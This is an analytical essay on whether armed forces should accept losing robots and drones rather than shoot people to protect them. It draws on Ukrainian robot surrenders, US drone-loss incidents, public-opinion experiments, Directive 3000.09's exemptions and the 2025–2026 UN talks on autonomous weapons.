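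Some Russian soldiers have surrendered to robots. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said it had taken a position in the Kharkiv region without sending in infantry. One robot blew up at the entrance to a dugout. When another approached, the Russians inside held up a sign saying they wanted to surrender, and drones led them to the Ukrainian lines. In January 2026, a Ukrainian manufacturer released a video of three Russian soldiers surrendering to one of its armed robots. The brigade and the manufacturer both have a reason to advertise the robots.

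When men come out of a dugout, a soldier facing them has to worry that it is a trick. A robot's operator can wait and see, because he risks only the robot. The July case looks like the restraint that Arkin hoped machines would make possible, although a person made the decision. It is weaker evidence of restraint toward civilians. An army can question prisoners or exchange them for its own, so the brigade had a military reason to hold its fire. And operators who were just as safe have hunted civilians around Kherson.

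### How governments reacted to losing drones

The surveillance drone that Iran shot down in June 2019 was a Navy version of the RQ-4 Global Hawk, worth well over $100 million. After Trump called off the strike that he said would have killed about 150 people, the United States imposed more sanctions and reportedly carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers. His national security adviser, John Bolton, later wrote that the decision was irrational and the death estimate unreliable. An Iranian general said that a crewed American aircraft with about 35 people aboard was flying near the drone and that Iran chose not to shoot at it. If that is true, both governments made the same distinction between people and equipment.

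In March 2023, two Russian fighter jets intercepted a US Reaper drone over the Black Sea. They dumped fuel on it, and one of them hit its propeller, so the operators had to bring it down in the water. The United States summoned the Russian ambassador, released the drone's video and kept flying in the region, but it did not retaliate with force.

*Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same gap between official policy and what people expect to happen. American policy treats a military drone as a military aircraft, so shooting one down should be as serious as shooting down a crewed jet. CSIS presented four hypothetical incidents to current and former operators and policymakers. Most first said that the response would be the same whether or not anyone was aboard, but they came to expect differences as they talked through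 the details. The study also notes the muted American reaction when Iran claimed to have brought down an RQ-170 stealth drone, though the secrecy of the aircraft and its mission might also explain that.

These cases show that governments don't treat the loss of a drone like the loss of a crew. They are weaker evidence of whether an army would let a drone be destroyed to spare a civilian. Retaliation cannot bring the drone back, whereas shooting someone who is about to destroy it might save it. Washington also had to worry that retaliating would start a war with Iran or Russia, a risk that doesn't arise when soldiers shoot a man who is pulling the battery out of a robot. A government that is very careful about retaliating could therefore still be careless about shooting civilians to protect a machine.

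A muted response may also invite more attacks. Participants in the CSIS study largely agreed that a naval commander would be quicker to shoot down an approaching drone than a crewed aircraft. An army that sends drones because it can accept losing them should therefore expect to lose more of them.

### What Americans say about soldiers and foreign civilians

Leaders also have to consider what voters will accept. In a survey experiment published in 2017, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war that began when Iran attacked an American aircraft carrier. The United States had invaded, lost 10,000 soldiers and stalled. It could either march on Tehran and lose another 20,000 soldiers, or destroy the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering. Each group of respondents read a different version of the attack on the city.

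| Attack on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Civilians killed per soldier saved | Share preferring it to the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional bombing | 100,000 | 5 | about 67% |
| Nuclear weapon | 100,000 | 5 | about 56% |
| Nuclear weapon | 2 million | 100 | about 48% |

Killing twenty times as many civilians reduced support for the nuclear attack by only about eight percentage points. These attacks target a city's population, which every doctrine in the debate over soldiers' risks, including Kasher and Yadlin's, forbids.

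In a 2018 article about less extreme attacks, Sagan and Valentino found that Americans give some weight to proportionality and due care, but are more willing to accept the deaths of foreign civilians when this protects American soldiers or when the civilians sympathise with the enemy. Voters, like governments, seem to rank lives in what Levy calls a death hierarchy.

Charli Carpenter and two colleagues argued in 2021 that the Iran experiment's design pushed people towards the attack, and that answers changed when the questions brought in the laws of war. People might also have chosen the bomb to save soldiers, end the war sooner or punish Iran, and the scenario didn't separate these motives.

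None of these experiments asked people to choose between civilians and machines, and their results fit two different guesses about what people would say. Americans may accept civilian deaths because they care so much about their soldiers, in which case most of that support should disappear when the army would lose only robots. Or they may accept them because they care little about foreigners, and then they may not want to spend $30 million to spare a few. The small effect of the extra 1.9 million deaths fits the second guess a little better.

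Researchers could easily test whether the public would accept losing machines to spare civilians. They could describe a building with four civilians inside and tell one group that the alternative to bombing it would kill a soldier, another that it would destroy a $15,000 robot, and a third that it would destroy a $30 million aircraft. They could add a version in which losing the aircraft leaves troops without protection for a week. Until someone runs a test like this, politicians who say the public would never tolerate such losses are guessing.

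### Could an enemy exploit a machine that won't defend itself?

An officer might accept all this and still object that an intelligent enemy would exploit the rule. Once fighters learn that a robot never shoots to save itself, they can take off their uniforms and walk up to it. They can pay children to throw a blanket over its cameras, or get a crowd to stand in front of a convoy of driverless trucks. They may then capture the robot and use it against its owners. This objection is serious because an enemy could work out the rule after seeing only a few encounters.

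Part of the answer is that the rule forbids shooting at someone only when the sole purpose is to save equipment. In a war, operators may still shoot an enemy fighter whom they have identified, even if he has taken off his uniform. The enemy gains only safety for people whom the operators cannot identify, most of whom will be civilians.

How much the army loses depends on how often the trick works. Suppose a $15,000 supply robot is captured on 1% of its trips if it shoots at people who come too close, and on 5% if it never shoots. Never shooting then costs an extra 0.04 × $15,000 = $600 per trip. If the robot that shoots would kill one civilian by mistake in every 1,000 trips, the army pays $600,000 for each civilian spared, far less than the $5 million it would cost to save a life elsewhere. But if the enemy learned to capture the robots that never shoot on half their trips, the cost would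 rise to about $7.4 million per civilian spared, and half the supplies would not arrive. The army would then have to change how it uses the robots.

It could do that without letting them shoot. It could send them at night or by other routes, use faster robots, or have a drone follow each convoy to see where a stolen robot goes. In 2022, Iranian vessels twice seized small American sailing drones, first in the Persian Gulf and then in the Red Sea. Each time, American warships and helicopters went to the scene, and the Iranians returned the drones without anyone firing a shot. The Navy said cameras were missing from two of them. That was a small loss compared with a gun battle, though a navy with no warship nearby would probably have lost the drones as well.

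Erasing a captured machine's data and locking its weapon would also make it less useful to the enemy. American officials said operators had erased sensitive software from a Reaper drone before it crashed into the Black Sea in 2023.

Keeping the rule secret would help a little, since a fighter might hesitate if he didn't know whether the robot would shoot. But secrecy would also frighten civilians who need to walk past the robot, and would stop deterring fighters once enough people had seen it back away.

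The objection can also be made on moral grounds. Kasher and Yadlin argued that high standards of care encourage terrorists to hide among civilians, and one could say that a robot that gives way rewards people for sending children to it. But a child is in much less danger walking up to a robot that won't shoot than to one that might. The people who send the child gain only a machine, and an army can limit what that machine is worth to them. The objection is stronger when the robot is guarding a clinic or a sleeping platoon, because giving way to fighters who drive civilians ahead of them may get people killed. The robot's operators then face the same terrible choice as soldiers whose enemy uses human shields, and a rule about protecting equipment doesn't settle it.

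### American policy in late 2026

The Pentagon's policy on reducing civilian harm dates mainly from a 2022 action plan and a 2023 instruction. They dealt with planning, training and the investigation of civilian deaths, not with how much equipment a commander should be ready to lose. In 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the department moved to close the offices that did much of this work.

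The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It exempts weapons that defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels" if a human supervises them and they select and attack only "materiel targets", meaning equipment.

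An uncrewed boat's gun would therefore skip the senior review if it targeted incoming drones, but would need the review if it targeted people approaching the boat. The officials could still approve that second use. The exception waives only the review, so anyone using the weapon still has to obey the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive doesn't specify how much civilian harm is acceptable to protect an uncrewed boat.

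The word "materiel" leaves a gap, because a pickup truck is equipment but usually has people in it. If a supervised weapon may fire at a truck that drives towards a robot, the exception could allow the same mistakes that soldiers made at checkpoints. The directive also does not apply to unarmed vehicles, such as a driverless truck escaping an ambush through a crowded market.

This wording may not last, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). Its aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect soldiers and allies if the revision cut testing or limited commanders' judgment. Exempting more weapons from senior review would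 make it easier to field one that shoots at people to save itself, even if nobody intended that.

AI suppliers may not be able to stop armed forces from using their models to fire in defense of equipment. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Under such a contract, a supplier could not prohibit firing to protect equipment if a government lawyer thought it was legal.

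Hegseth is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to start working by October 2027, to bring the military's drone programmes together. According to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on each fight than the United States does.

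Trying to win the cost exchange, which means making the enemy spend or lose more than one's own side does, could help civilians or hurt them. It requires large numbers of cheap machines, and those are the easiest to give up. But a drone that goes in low, finds a family and gets shot down has cost the enemy almost nothing, so a command that judges officers by the exchange will count it only as a loss. Unless the command also records avoided civilian deaths as a result that justifies losing drones, its officers will learn not to risk drones to prevent those deaths.

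### What the treaty talks left out

The December 2025 draft by the UN expert group (the GGE on LAWS) contains no rule on whether a weapon may defend itself, but two of its proposed measures come close. The first is that states should make sure they can deactivate an autonomous weapon in time or that it can destroy or disable itself, which assumes that they are ready to lose it. The second is that they should restrict such weapons to "military objects". A person is not an object, so on a strict reading a robot could not shoot at anyone who approached it, even to save itself. But this restriction is only something that states "should" apply, and the group has agreed on the wording provisionally.

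Nearly 130 countries then agreed on a text in September 2026 (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called it a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty, although it did not reflect all the progress states had made. Magnus Løvold, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), called it heavily watered down. He supports a treaty, so he had reason to be disappointed, but a text that states had weakened is unlikely to contain a new rule on self-protection.

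The review conference in November went the same way. By Løvold's account, a clear majority at first backed talks on a binding protocol by 2028. The conference works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. At about two in the morning on the last night, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three the proposal said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

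If states draft a rule on machines that protect themselves, they will probably find it easier to agree on defence against incoming weapons than on what an uncrewed boat may do when a fishing boat comes too close. Turkey already reads the UN text as allowing self-protection within limits a human has authorised, and the American exception allows much the same thing. Shooting down a missile about to hit an uncrewed boat usually kills nobody.
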